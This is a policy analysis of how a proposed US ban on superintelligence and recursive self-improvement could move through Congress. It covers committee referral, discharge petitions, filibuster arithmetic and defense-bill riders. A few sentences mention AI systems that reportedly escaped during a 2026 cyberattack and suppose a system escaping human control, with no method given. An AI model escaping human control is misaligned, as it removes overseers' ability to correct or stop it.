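In the House, the speaker refers a bill to a primary committee and can add others, each of which considers only the provisions in its own field. Unless the speaker gives the additional committees a deadline, any of them can hold up the bill by doing nothing. A single bill can go to many committees. CongressDocket's page on the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, a 2025 House bill to suspend some state AI laws, lists twelve panels, including Armed Services, Financial Services, and Education and Workforce, though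 the count may include subcommittees.

A Senate bill that regulates AI companies will probably go to Commerce, whichever department would carry it out. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill went there even though it would give the testing to the Department of Energy. The technology a bill covers does not determine the referral either. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote a 2025 bill about preparing the military for artificial general intelligence, which it defined in almost the same words that Hawley and Blumenthal used for superintelligence. The Senate sent that bill to Armed Services, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

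### Where the Sanders–Casar bill would go

If Sanders and Casar reintroduce S. 5493 in January, at least five Senate committees could claim jurisdiction over part of it. The table lists each committee's Republican chair in the 119th Congress, followed by its senior Democrat, who usually becomes chair when Democrats win control of the Senate. The party has to approve each choice.

| Part of the bill | Senate committee | House committee |
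|---|---|---|
| Rules and approvals for AI companies | Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Cruz; Cantwell) | Energy and Commerce (Guthrie; Pallone) |
| Prison terms and dissolution of companies | Judiciary (Grassley; Durbin, who is retiring) | Judiciary (Jordan; Raskin) |
| A new cabinet department | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (Paul; Peters, who is retiring) | Oversight and Government Reform (Comer; Garcia) |
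| International agreements | Foreign Relations (Risch; Shaheen, who is retiring) | Foreign Affairs (Mast; Meeks) |
| Export controls | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (Scott; Warren) | Foreign Affairs (Mast; Meeks) |
| Testing at Energy Department laboratories, if the sponsors added it | Energy and Natural Resources (Lee; Heinrich) | Science, Space, and Technology (Babin; Lofgren) |

In the Senate, export control bills go to the banking committee because it oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports (Future of Life Institute, *AI Primer for Congress*, 2026).

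Only one Senate committee would receive the bill. Commerce is the most likely, because the bill mainly concerns what companies may build and sell, and because Sanders's data center moratorium also went there. But Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs is responsible for the organization of the executive branch, so it would have a serious claim to a bill that creates a cabinet department.

In the House, the primary committee for a ban would probably be Energy and Commerce, which has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress, according to the Future of Life Institute. Judiciary, Oversight and Foreign Affairs would probably each receive parts of the bill. The Science Committee might too, as it did with Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

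The sponsors can influence which committees receive the bill by how they draft it. Without the new department and the foreign policy provisions, the bill would avoid the Oversight and Foreign Affairs committees in the House. Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement could only add a crime to the federal criminal code, which would probably send it to Judiciary in both chambers. Hawley and Blumenthal sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee and know the subject better than most of their colleagues. But a purely criminal bill would have no regulator to decide which systems it covered.

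### What happened to earlier AI bills

Most of the AI bills in the 119th Congress stopped at committee referral. Public trackers list no hearing or markup for Hawley and Blumenthal's bill or for the data center moratorium. S. 3952, an AI standards bill from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, went to the Commerce Committee in February 2026, and the tracking site FastDemocracy shows no action since. Its testing standards would be voluntary, and Cantwell cosponsored it, so opposition to strict regulation cannot fully explain why the bills stalled.

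At least two AI bills had passed one chamber by August 2026, according to a list published by Steptoe that month. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, and the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. The KIDS Act's sponsor, Brett Guthrie, chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, so he could schedule the markup himself.

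Minority members of a committee can ask for a markup but can't schedule one. At a Senate Banking hearing on AI in June 2026, Elizabeth Warren and other members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). If Warren becomes chair in January, she can schedule one herself.

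Hawley chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans to investigate the company's role in the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sworn testimony about how AI systems escaped could persuade members who distrust activists' predictions to support a ban. But Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January and will then need a Democratic chair to continue the investigation.

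A committee's approval does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. In 2024, when Cantwell last chaired Commerce, the committee approved two AI bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and the CREATE AI Act dealt with research resources. Neither became law, even though the SIIA, a software industry association, endorsed both and they would have helped the industry far more than they restricted it.

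### What the chairs want

Ted Cruz, who chairs Commerce until the new Congress begins, has used the position mainly to argue against regulation. When he published his AI framework, his committee announced a hearing on encouraging innovation by "preventing overregulation" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). His position had shifted slightly by the fall of 2026, when he said that "independent judges" should have some role in AI safety, though he still wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

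Cantwell is much more willing to regulate. She said in a newsletter article republished by Rep. Lieu's office that she is "committed" to developing a federal standard. She also joined 16 colleagues in urging Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. But her October framework relies on standards, tests and audits. Roll Call writes that companies would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" as a safety incident. This suggests she is far from supporting a ban, since it implies that some self-improvement would be safe and legal.

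A committee aide told Roll Call that the framework might become several bills and that the penalties were still open. Supporters of a ban could therefore offer a narrow prohibition as an amendment when Cantwell's bill comes up for markup, which would need only a majority of the committee members voting. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat on Commerce, is an obvious person to approach. In a letter on 19 November, he urged the two candidates for Senate majority leader to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). The wording is cautious, but Hickenlooper is a former governor with a moderate reputation, and his interest makes the idea harder to dismiss as a progressive cause.

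Amendments can also weaken a bill. A chair who dislikes S. 5493 could bring it to markup and replace its entire text with a testing requirement. The bill would then reach the floor under the same number but without the ban.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair House Energy and Commerce. He has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech", as Bracy (2026) reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. That promise is compatible with a ban but does not commit him to one, and he is also interested in companies that set personalized prices. The Democrats on his committee disagree. Scott Peters of California, a moderate, called the discussion of AI so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Bracy also quotes a suggestion that the committee may gain Manny Rutinel, a newly elected Colorado Democrat who helped write his state's AI law.

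The Science Committee would probably go to Zoe Lofgren, who opposed California's much milder safety bill in 2024. She and Pallone are ex officio co-chairs of a commission on AI that House Democrats set up in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). Ted Lieu, one of its main co-chairs, told the Miami Herald that the commission would give Hakeem Jeffries a legislative framework by the end of 2026. Since two likely committee chairs helped lead the work, the framework will probably be the starting point in the House. The commission is unlikely to propose a ban, because its official purpose is to develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community".

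### A select committee on AI

Some senators think the existing committees are too slow or too divided to handle AI. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, outside its permanent committee system. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties to create one at the start of the next Congress. By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to act quickly on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

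The resolution creating such a committee would determine whether it could send bills to the floor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, established in 1976, has that power, while the Special Committee on Aging can only study problems and hold hearings. Sen. Ruben Gallego's proposed committee looks closer to the Aging committee. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, it would have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations", but other committees would presumably have to turn these into bills. Hickenlooper likewise wants a select committee to "complement" existing ones.

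The creation of the Department of Homeland Security is the best argument that a select committee would speed up the process. In June 2002, the House set up a nine-member select committee to combine the recommendations of a dozen permanent committees into one bill. The House passed the bill on 26 July, about five weeks after creating the committee. S. 5493 would also create a department and fall under many committees' jurisdictions, so the same method would suit it well. But in 2002 the president and the leaders of both parties already wanted a new department, and the committee only had to decide what form the department would take.

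House Democrats had a less encouraging experience with climate change. In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming, but John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, resisted losing control of the subject. The new committee held many hearings but had no power to report bills, and the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce.

Schumer's record also worries some advocates. In 2023, as majority leader, he held a series of private meetings on AI with senators, technology executives and outside experts. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this "a consequential mistake". They had written to Schumer in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings. The process produced a policy roadmap in May 2024, eleven months after Schumer launched it, but no comprehensive law.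 The private meetings probably were not the main reason, since Congress was divided and the two parties disagreed. Still, the roadmap let the Senate appear busy while it put off choosing between competing bills.

Chris Van Hollen, who lost to Schumer, instead proposed creating a bipartisan joint committee and strengthening oversight by existing committees, while letting bipartisan AI bills move ahead in the meantime (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). This would reduce the risk of delay because bills would not have to wait for the new committee to finish its work.

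A select committee would take time to set up even if Schumer supported it. The Senate would have to pass a resolution, which opponents could debate at length, and then the leaders would have to choose members and hire staff. A committee that started work in March 2027 and took a year to report would deliver its recommendations in the middle of the presidential primaries. A single permanent committee could handle a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement, so a select committee without power to report bills would most likely delay it.

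### Going around a committee chair

Party leaders usually defer to committee chairs on the subjects their committees handle. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told the Miami Herald in 2026 that on AI he would look to Guthrie's committee. But leaders can bypass a chair when they want to.

Senators can use Rule XIV to bypass committee. Congressional records usually describe a new bill as "read twice and referred" to a committee, because senators let both readings happen on the same day. If a senator objects, the second reading has to wait for another legislative day. If a senator objects again after that reading, the bill goes directly on the calendar of business that the full Senate can take up. If Sanders introduced a bill on Tuesday 12 January 2027 and the Senate adjourned that evening, the bill could be on the calendar by Wednesday.

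Any senator can use the rule, but it only puts a bill on the list from which the majority leader, by custom, chooses what the Senate tries to debate. Opponents can then force a vote that needs the support of 60 senators. Sanders would therefore need Schumer's cooperation.

He would also need to be fairly sure of his support before a vote. In 2019, Mitch McConnell, then the Republican majority leader, used Rule XIV to bring up the Green New Deal, a progressive climate plan, because he wanted to embarrass Democrats. Most of them voted "present" to avoid taking sides, and the measure failed by 57 votes to none. A premature vote on superintelligence could end in a similarly lopsided defeat, which opponents would cite for years.

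The speaker has more direct control of the House through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills. The majority party traditionally holds nine of its thirteen seats, and the speaker chooses the majority's members. The committee can send a bill to the floor even if no other committee has approved it. Democrats did this in 2021 with a large bill on voting and campaign finance, which the House passed on 3 March without a committee markup. So if Jeffries were speaker and wanted a vote on a ban, Pallone could not prevent it.

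The speaker can also bring up a bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate and bars floor amendments. Passage requires two thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if all 435 members take part. With 260 Democrats in favor, a ban would need 30 Republican votes.

### The discharge petition and the Epstein files

If both the chair and the speaker refuse, House members can still force a vote with a discharge petition, which they can file once a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days (roughly, days when the House meets). If the House met 12 days a month, a bill introduced in early January 2027 would qualify in the second half of March. Seven legislative days after the 218th member signs, a signer can call for a vote, and the speaker must schedule it within two legislative days. Sponsors often file the petition on a Rules Committee resolution that sets the terms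 for debating the bill, which also avoids dealing separately with each committee that holds part of the bill.

Sponsors can save time by introducing a bill before they need it. In January 2023, Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, introduced a minor bill whose text his party could later replace. When a dispute over the federal debt limit became urgent that May, the bill had already been in committee long enough for Democrats to start a discharge petition. They never got the 218 signatures needed to force a floor vote, but supporters of a ban could use the same method to be ready for the next AI disaster.

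The Epstein Files Transparency Act is the most famous recent success. In July 2025, Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the bill, which would require the Justice Department to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson opposed it. Massie opened a discharge petition on 2 September, and three other Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Lauren Boebert and Nancy Mace, signed it. Members can withdraw their names until a petition is complete, so the White House pressed the Republican signers to do so, including in a meeting with Boebert in the Situation Room, but none of them withdrew.

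The last signature came from Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who won a special election on 23 September. Johnson did not swear her in until 12 November, seven weeks later, and she signed that day. Trump then reversed his position. The House passed the bill on 18 November by 427 votes to 1, and the Senate agreed to it the same day without a recorded vote. Trump signed it into law on 19 November, a week after the 218th signature.

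Casar and his allies could not expect a ban to move like Massie's petition, which had the entire minority party behind it and needed only four members of the majority. In 2027 Republicans will be in the minority, and most of them are unlikely to sign a petition for a ban that Trump opposes. Without any Republicans, the sponsors would need 218 of about 260 Democrats. If 100 of those signatures came from the Congressional Progressive Caucus, 118 of the other 160 Democrats, or almost three quarters, would still have to defy their own leaders. If that many Democrats wanted a vote, Jeffries would probably schedule one to avoid the embarrassment. Even with 20 Republican signatures, the sponsors would need 98 of those 160 Democrats, which is still a majority.

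The Epstein bill was also politically simple. Many Republicans had promised voters they would release the files, and few members wanted to explain a vote to keep them secret. No industry stood to lose billions of dollars. A member who declines to sign a petition for a superintelligence ban can more easily defend that choice by saying the definition is too broad or that a ban might help China.

A petition would also skip the committee markup, where problems in a bill's text are normally fixed. The Epstein bill required one department to publish documents it already had, but S. 5493 would create crimes, a department and a licensing system, and its definition of a precursor may cover AI products already on sale. These provisions would reach the floor unrevised unless the sponsors had negotiated changes beforehand.

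A discharge petition works only in the House. The Senate approved the Epstein bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator could have blocked, and Cruz or another opponent would almost certainly object to a ban. Without unanimous consent, a bill that reaches the House floor by petition may not pass the Senate. After a petition on health insurance subsidies reached 218 signatures in December 2025, the House passed a three-year extension in January 2026 by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor, but the Senate did not pass it.

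## Reaching 60 votes in the Senate

A Senate minority can filibuster a bill, blocking it by refusing to end debate. In the new Congress, the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. A testing law might attract that many. A full ban would probably fail even without the filibuster, because too many Democrats would oppose it.

### How a minority blocks a bill

Before the Senate can debate a bill, it has to agree to a motion to proceed. Opponents can filibuster that motion and then the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. The majority can end either filibuster with a cloture vote, which requires three fifths of all senators, normally 60. Sixteen senators have to sign a cloture motion, and the vote usually comes two session days later. If cloture succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours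 before the Senate votes on the motion or the bill. That final vote needs only a simple majority.

Suppose Chuck Schumer, as majority leader, files a cloture motion on the motion to proceed on Monday 1 March 2027. If 60 senators vote for cloture on Wednesday and opponents then use all 30 hours of debate, with the clock running overnight, the Senate takes up the bill on Thursday evening. Schumer then files a second cloture motion, on the bill itself. If the Senate meets on Friday but not over the weekend, it votes on that motion on Monday 8 March and, if opponents again use all 30 hours, on passage on Tuesday evening. Even a minority too small to stop the bill can therefore take up nine days, which Schumer may prefer to spend on health care and tariffs.

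Opponents of a bill don't have to speak at any point. They don't even have to attend the cloture vote, because cloture requires 60 votes in favor regardless of how many senators vote against it. A vote of 59 to none would fail. After a failed vote, the majority leader usually moves on to other business. The website Legislative Procedure argues that this is partly the majority's choice, since leaders could keep a bill on the floor and make its opponents talk. It says senators prefer the predictability and convenience of cloture votes.

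The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but any senator can block this by objecting. In September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act this way and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Two shortcuts make it easier to start debate. *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (Davis 2015) explains that if both party leaders and seven more senators from each party sign the cloture motion, the Senate can vote on it the next day of session and skip the 30 hours on the motion to proceed. Republican leader John Thune is unlikely to sign such a motion for a ban that Trump opposes. The other shortcut is a "message" from the House, which the Senate can take up by simple majority. Republicans considered using one for a voter identification bill in March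 2026, according to Semafor's *How the Senate will take up the voter ID bill*. The House could put the ban's text into a bill that the Senate had already passed and send it back. Supporters would avoid a filibuster of the motion to proceed but still need 60 votes to end debate on the ban itself.

### The count for a testing law, a pause and a ban

Each Democrat who votes against cloture has to be replaced by another Republican:

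Republicans needed = 60 − (56 − Democrats lost) = 4 + Democrats lost

Any major AI bill would probably lose some Democratic votes. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist who has written a book on the filibuster, does not expect Democrats to vote "in lockstep" (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). The new Democratic senators include moderates from Republican-leaning states, such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas.

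The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. For the testing law, it assumes that two Democrats vote no because of the burden on companies and that six Republicans vote yes: Josh Hawley, who has written such a bill, and five others alarmed by the break-ins of summer 2026. For the pause, it assumes that ten Democrats vote no because they fear the effect on jobs or on competition with China, and that three Republicans vote yes. For the full ban, it assumes that half the Democrats vote no and one Republican votes yes. This may overstate Democratic support, since few Democratic senators other than Bernie Sanders have called for a ban.

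| | Testing law | Pause | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats against (assumed) | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Democrats in favor | 54 | 46 | 28 |
| Republicans needed to reach 60 | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| Republicans in favor (assumed) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total in favor | 60 | 49 | 29 |
| Votes short of 60 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Votes short of 51 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

The testing law has no votes to spare, so it would fail if one supporter were absent. If only one Republican supported it, it would have 55 votes, enough to pass the Senate if not for the filibuster.

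The filibuster matters less to the other two bills because, even if the Senate needed only a simple majority, the pause would be two votes short and the full ban 22 short. Sponsors of the full ban would need 51 votes, since Vice President JD Vance would presumably break a tie against them. With one Republican in favor, they would have to keep 50 of the 56 Democrats.

### Whether four Republicans would vote yes

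Hashim, who predicts a strong testing law in early 2027, thinks finding four Republicans to support it "should also be easier than ever". The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein is much more pessimistic about Democratic bills in general. According to Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), he calls Lisa Murkowski of Alaska "pretty much the only plausible Republican" to join Democrats on most of them, which would leave those bills short of 60 votes.

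The election that gave Democrats nine more seats also removed some of the Republicans most likely to compromise. Susan Collins, who helped lead the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, lost her Maine seat to the Democrat Troy Jackson. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who often broke with Trump, did not run again. The remaining Republicans may be more willing to defy Trump after the party's losses, as Hashim expects, but many represent states where Trump's voters still decide Republican primaries.

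Bernstein was writing about most bills, though, and views on AI follow party lines less closely than views on taxes or voting rights do. Hawley would probably vote for mandatory testing whatever Murkowski does, and Kennedy has at least sponsored his own AI safety bill. The Senate can also still pass compromises on difficult subjects. In November 2026, it approved a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). But that bill makes it easier for companies to build things, and Republicans more naturally support that than a law that could keep an AI model off the market.

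Hashim's optimism seems reasonable for a testing law if Democrats stay nearly united. Bernstein's estimate is a better guide to a full ban, which has no known Republican supporter in the Senate.

### Abolishing the filibuster

Ending debate on a formal change to the Senate's rules takes two thirds of those voting, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. A majority can get around this with the "nuclear option", which changes how the Senate applies a rule without changing its text. The majority leader typically waits for a cloture vote to fail, then claims that a simple majority is enough. The presiding officer rejects the claim because it contradicts the rule. The leader appeals, and a simple majority votes to overturn the ruling, which sets a new precedent.

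Democrats used this method in 2013 to end the 60-vote requirement for most presidential nominees, and Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Neither party has used it to abolish the filibuster for legislation.

With 56 seats, Democrats could lose five votes and still have the 51 they need. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four members of the caucus who have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster: John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King, a Maine independent. If all four voted no, Schumer could lose only one more. Mesa (2026) writes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that Andy Kim of New Jersey has called a rules change "a double-edged sword" and wants to try other approaches first.

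Schumer has avoided taking a position on abolishing the filibuster. When a reporter asked him on 1 December, he said that Democrats would discuss it "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). Chris Van Hollen, whom he had just defeated for majority leader, wants to end the 60-vote rule but said the decision belonged to the whole caucus. Ed Markey of Massachusetts also wants to discuss the filibuster. Some new members are more definite. During the Michigan primary, Abdul El-Sayed called for abolition, while Gary Peters, the Democrat he was running to replace, wanted only to "reassess" the rule (Washington Examiner, *Retiring Senate Democrats open door to anti-filibuster successors*).

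Supporters of abolishing the filibuster argue that voters elect a majority to govern and that 41 senators should not be able to block it. Opponents worry about what the other party would do with the same power. Fetterman has warned that Republicans could "fundamentally change the entire government and country", as Phillips (2026) reports in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*. Republican Senator Mike Rounds says the 60-vote rule leads to more consensus.

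Abolishing the filibuster would make a superintelligence ban easier to repeal, which matters to supporters who want it to be permanent. Repeal would normally need 60 Senate votes while the filibuster exists but only 51 without it, along with the agreement of the House and the president. Since companies might lobby for repeal for years, the 60-vote rule could help the ban's supporters more after enactment than it hurts them before.

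Abolishing the filibuster would also do little to help any AI bill that Trump vetoed. Democrats therefore have a reason to postpone that fight until after the 2028 presidential election, which they might win. Bernstein thinks the filibuster "will be doomed" if they do. Ending it could help a ban pass in 2029, but would also make the ban easier to repeal.

### A talking filibuster

Some senators want a talking filibuster, which would make opponents speak for as long as they hold up a bill. Van Hollen told colleagues that "extended debate is different than blocking legislation while sitting at home". In 2026, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, suggested using a talking filibuster to pass a voting bill without 60 votes, according to KSL's *Mike Lee's election bill hits some snags in the Senate*.

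The majority could try this under the existing rules, which generally limit each senator to two speeches on the same question in one legislative day. The Senate can keep the same legislative day going for weeks by recessing instead of adjourning. If all 44 Republicans gave two four-hour speeches against an AI bill, they would talk for 352 hours, or nearly 15 days around the clock. Each amendment raises a new question, so every senator can then speak twice more.

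Democrats would have the harder schedule. Republicans could hold the floor one at a time, while almost all the Democrats would have to stay nearby, because an opponent could demand proof at any time that 51 senators were present. The delay would also hold up nominations and spending bills. Supporters of a ban might still welcome two weeks in which its opponents had to explain on television why companies should be free to build superintelligence.

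In January 2022, Schumer proposed a rules change that would have let Democrats pass a voting rights bill by simple majority once its opponents had finished speaking. It failed because Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona voted with the Republicans. The other 48 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, including Warner, King and Rosen. Those three senators' opposition to abolishing the filibuster entirely therefore doesn't mean they would reject every narrower change.

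### Exceptions for particular subjects

The Senate can pass some budget bills by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. In 2021, Brookings' *Filibuster reform is coming* proposed a similar exception for voting bills, called "democracy reconciliation". In July 2026, Bernstein's *The Democracy Agenda*, published in Good Politics/Bad Politics, called for an exception for democratic reforms, including changes to the Supreme Court.

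None of the prominent proposals to change the filibuster includes an exception for AI. Supporters of an exception could argue that Congress may need to act within days if a system escapes human control, and that 41 senators should not be able to block it. But someone would have to decide which bills qualified, since a privacy law, a subsidy for data centers and a ban on superintelligence could all count as AI bills. A later majority could also use the exception to repeal the ban or override state AI laws.

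A narrower exception might cover only emergency measures that expire after, say, 90 days unless 60 senators vote to extend them. This would allow a temporary pause after a disaster without making every AI law easy to pass or repeal. The same five-defection limit would apply. Schumer would also have to persuade Democrats to use the nuclear option for AI before using it for voting rights, a use most of them have wanted for much longer.

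Exceptions also tend to grow. Sarah Binder, a scholar of Congress at Brookings, said of the earlier exceptions for nominees that it is "hard to put the toothpaste back in the tube".

### The Merkley–Daines plan and other reforms

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, proposed changes to Senate rules in October 2026. Their plan would end cloture votes on motions to proceed, amendments and nominations but keep the one before final passage, according to Merkley's office (*Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”*, 2026). It would also cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12.

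The plan would matter most to bills with support from both parties. Once such a bill cleared committee, the Senate could pass it quickly with a two-thirds vote. Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) describes a second track, on which "robustly bipartisan" bills could pass by simple majority. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill might qualify for this second track if enough Republicans on the Commerce Committee supported it. In the illustration above, it would then have nine more votes than it needed. The Sanders–Casar ban would almost certainly not qualify without Republican support.

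Merkley and Daines want a vote on their plan before Daines leaves, but it is a formal rules change and needs 67 votes. Van Hollen and Tim Kaine of Virginia have endorsed the plan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules* (2026), but Roll Call considers it unlikely to take effect soon. Legislative Procedure objects that the plan would limit debate and make it harder for individual senators to offer amendments. As a result, a senator like John Hickenlooper, who has asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, might have fewer chances to add that ban to someone else's bill.

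*A Senate Rules Reform Package*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, proposes letting a majority end debate after five days and requiring a vote whenever no senator wants to speak. It would also set a two-hour limit on debate over most motions to proceed. Senators would still have time to argue about a bill, but 41 of them could no longer block it indefinitely.

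### Action by Republicans before January

Republicans control the Senate until 3 January 2027 and could abolish the filibuster first. Just the News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* (2026) suggests that Democrats have given them a reason to do so by refusing to promise to keep it. Republicans hold 53 seats, so they could lose three votes and still abolish it with Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote.

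Trump spent much of 2026 demanding that Senate Republicans end the filibuster so they could pass the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring voters to show identification and prove citizenship. Thune repeatedly answered that he did not have the votes. He does plan to keep the Senate working longer hours before the new Congress begins, according to Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026), but that won't persuade the Republicans who want to keep the filibuster.

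If Republicans abolished the filibuster before January, they would have a few weeks to pass bills by simple majority, perhaps including one that blocked state AI laws. Democrats would then have the same power. Trump's veto would protect Republicans from most of the consequences until January 2029, so the risk is smaller than under a Democratic president, but it is still considerable for a party that has just lost nine seats. Abolition therefore looks unlikely, and would help a testing law far more than a ban if it happened.

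### The ban on human cloning

Congress spent a decade trying to ban human cloning, and most members agreed that nobody should clone a baby. The bills failed because members disagreed about research on cloned embryos. Some scientists wanted to create them to obtain stem cells for treating disease. Opponents believed this meant creating and destroying human life.

The Senate held its first major vote on banning human cloning in February 1998, a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Republican leaders tried to bring up a bill that would also have banned cloning embryos for research. The motion to end debate on taking up the bill needed 60 votes but failed, 42 to 54. The Senate had only 45 Democrats, so at least nine of its 55 Republicans voted no.

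In 2001 the House chose a broad ban on human cloning. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, proposed up to ten years in prison for anyone who created a cloned human embryo, whether for research or for a pregnancy. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned cloning only when it was intended to start a pregnancy. The House rejected the substitute by 249 votes to 178, then passed Weldon's bill on 31 July by 265 to 162. The same share of the Senate would have been 62 votes.

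In the Senate, the two factions each had their own bill. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the broad ban. Dianne Feinstein of California and Ted Kennedy of Massachusetts, both Democrats, wanted to ban cloned babies but allow the research. They had the support of Orrin Hatch of Utah, a Republican opponent of abortion who thought the research could save lives. Neither side had 60 votes, and in 2002 the two sides could not agree on terms for a debate. The House passed the broad ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate never did, although Republicans had regained control of it.

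Each faction preferred no law to the other's version. Supporters of the broad cloning ban thought a narrow one would give legal approval to creating and then destroying embryos, while supporters of research thought the broad ban would send scientists to prison for seeking cures. In 2007, after Democrats had taken the House, Diana DeGette of Colorado brought up a narrow ban, and it failed by 213 votes to 204. The United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids cloning a human being.

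The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill could divide Democrats in the same way. A senator may want to forbid a machine that could overpower humanity and still oppose a ban on current models that write code or help design drugs. Greg Casar's proposed "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement resembles Greenwood's substitute because it is meant to separate the feared outcome from useful research. Some supporters of the broader ban may reject the skinny bill because they think companies could keep building more dangerous systems until it was too late to stop.

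A compromise may be easier on AI than it was on embryos. The objection to a narrow AI ban is mostly practical, so evidence that the government could detect and stop self-improvement might overcome it. Evidence that a ban could be enforced would not have satisfied someone who believed that an embryo was a person. But hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, whereas Trump openly wants the United States to win a race to superintelligence. Even a narrow AI ban would therefore face opposition to its central aim.

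Weldon's supporters won in the House by defeating the narrow version, and then had no bill that could pass the Senate. With at least 260 House seats, Democrats could make the same mistake in 2027 by passing a broad superintelligence ban before finding out which version their senators would support.

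## Attaching a ban to a defense, spending or budget bill

A ban that would fail on its own could still become law as part of a must-pass bill, which Congress is under strong pressure to enact each year. The most promising such bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and has often carried laws on other subjects. Riders on government funding bills mainly restrict federal agencies, so they would have little effect on a private AI laboratory. A budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate without Republican votes, but it could probably only tax the training of powerful AI, because Senate rules exclude most outright prohibitions from such bills.

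### How provisions get into the defense bill

The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write their own NDAA, usually by early summer, and their members can offer amendments at markup. Other members can offer theirs only on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote, and in July 2026 it allowed 320, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a few senators can hold up the bill until they get votes on their amendments. They did so for about a month in 2025, until leaders agreed to hold separate votes on 17 amendments and approve another 48 as a package, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal* (2025).

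The committees' leaders then merge the two versions, often without a formal conference committee. They published their text for fiscal 2026 on 8 December 2025, as an amendment to an unrelated bill. The House passed it 312 to 112 two days later, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 17 December, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

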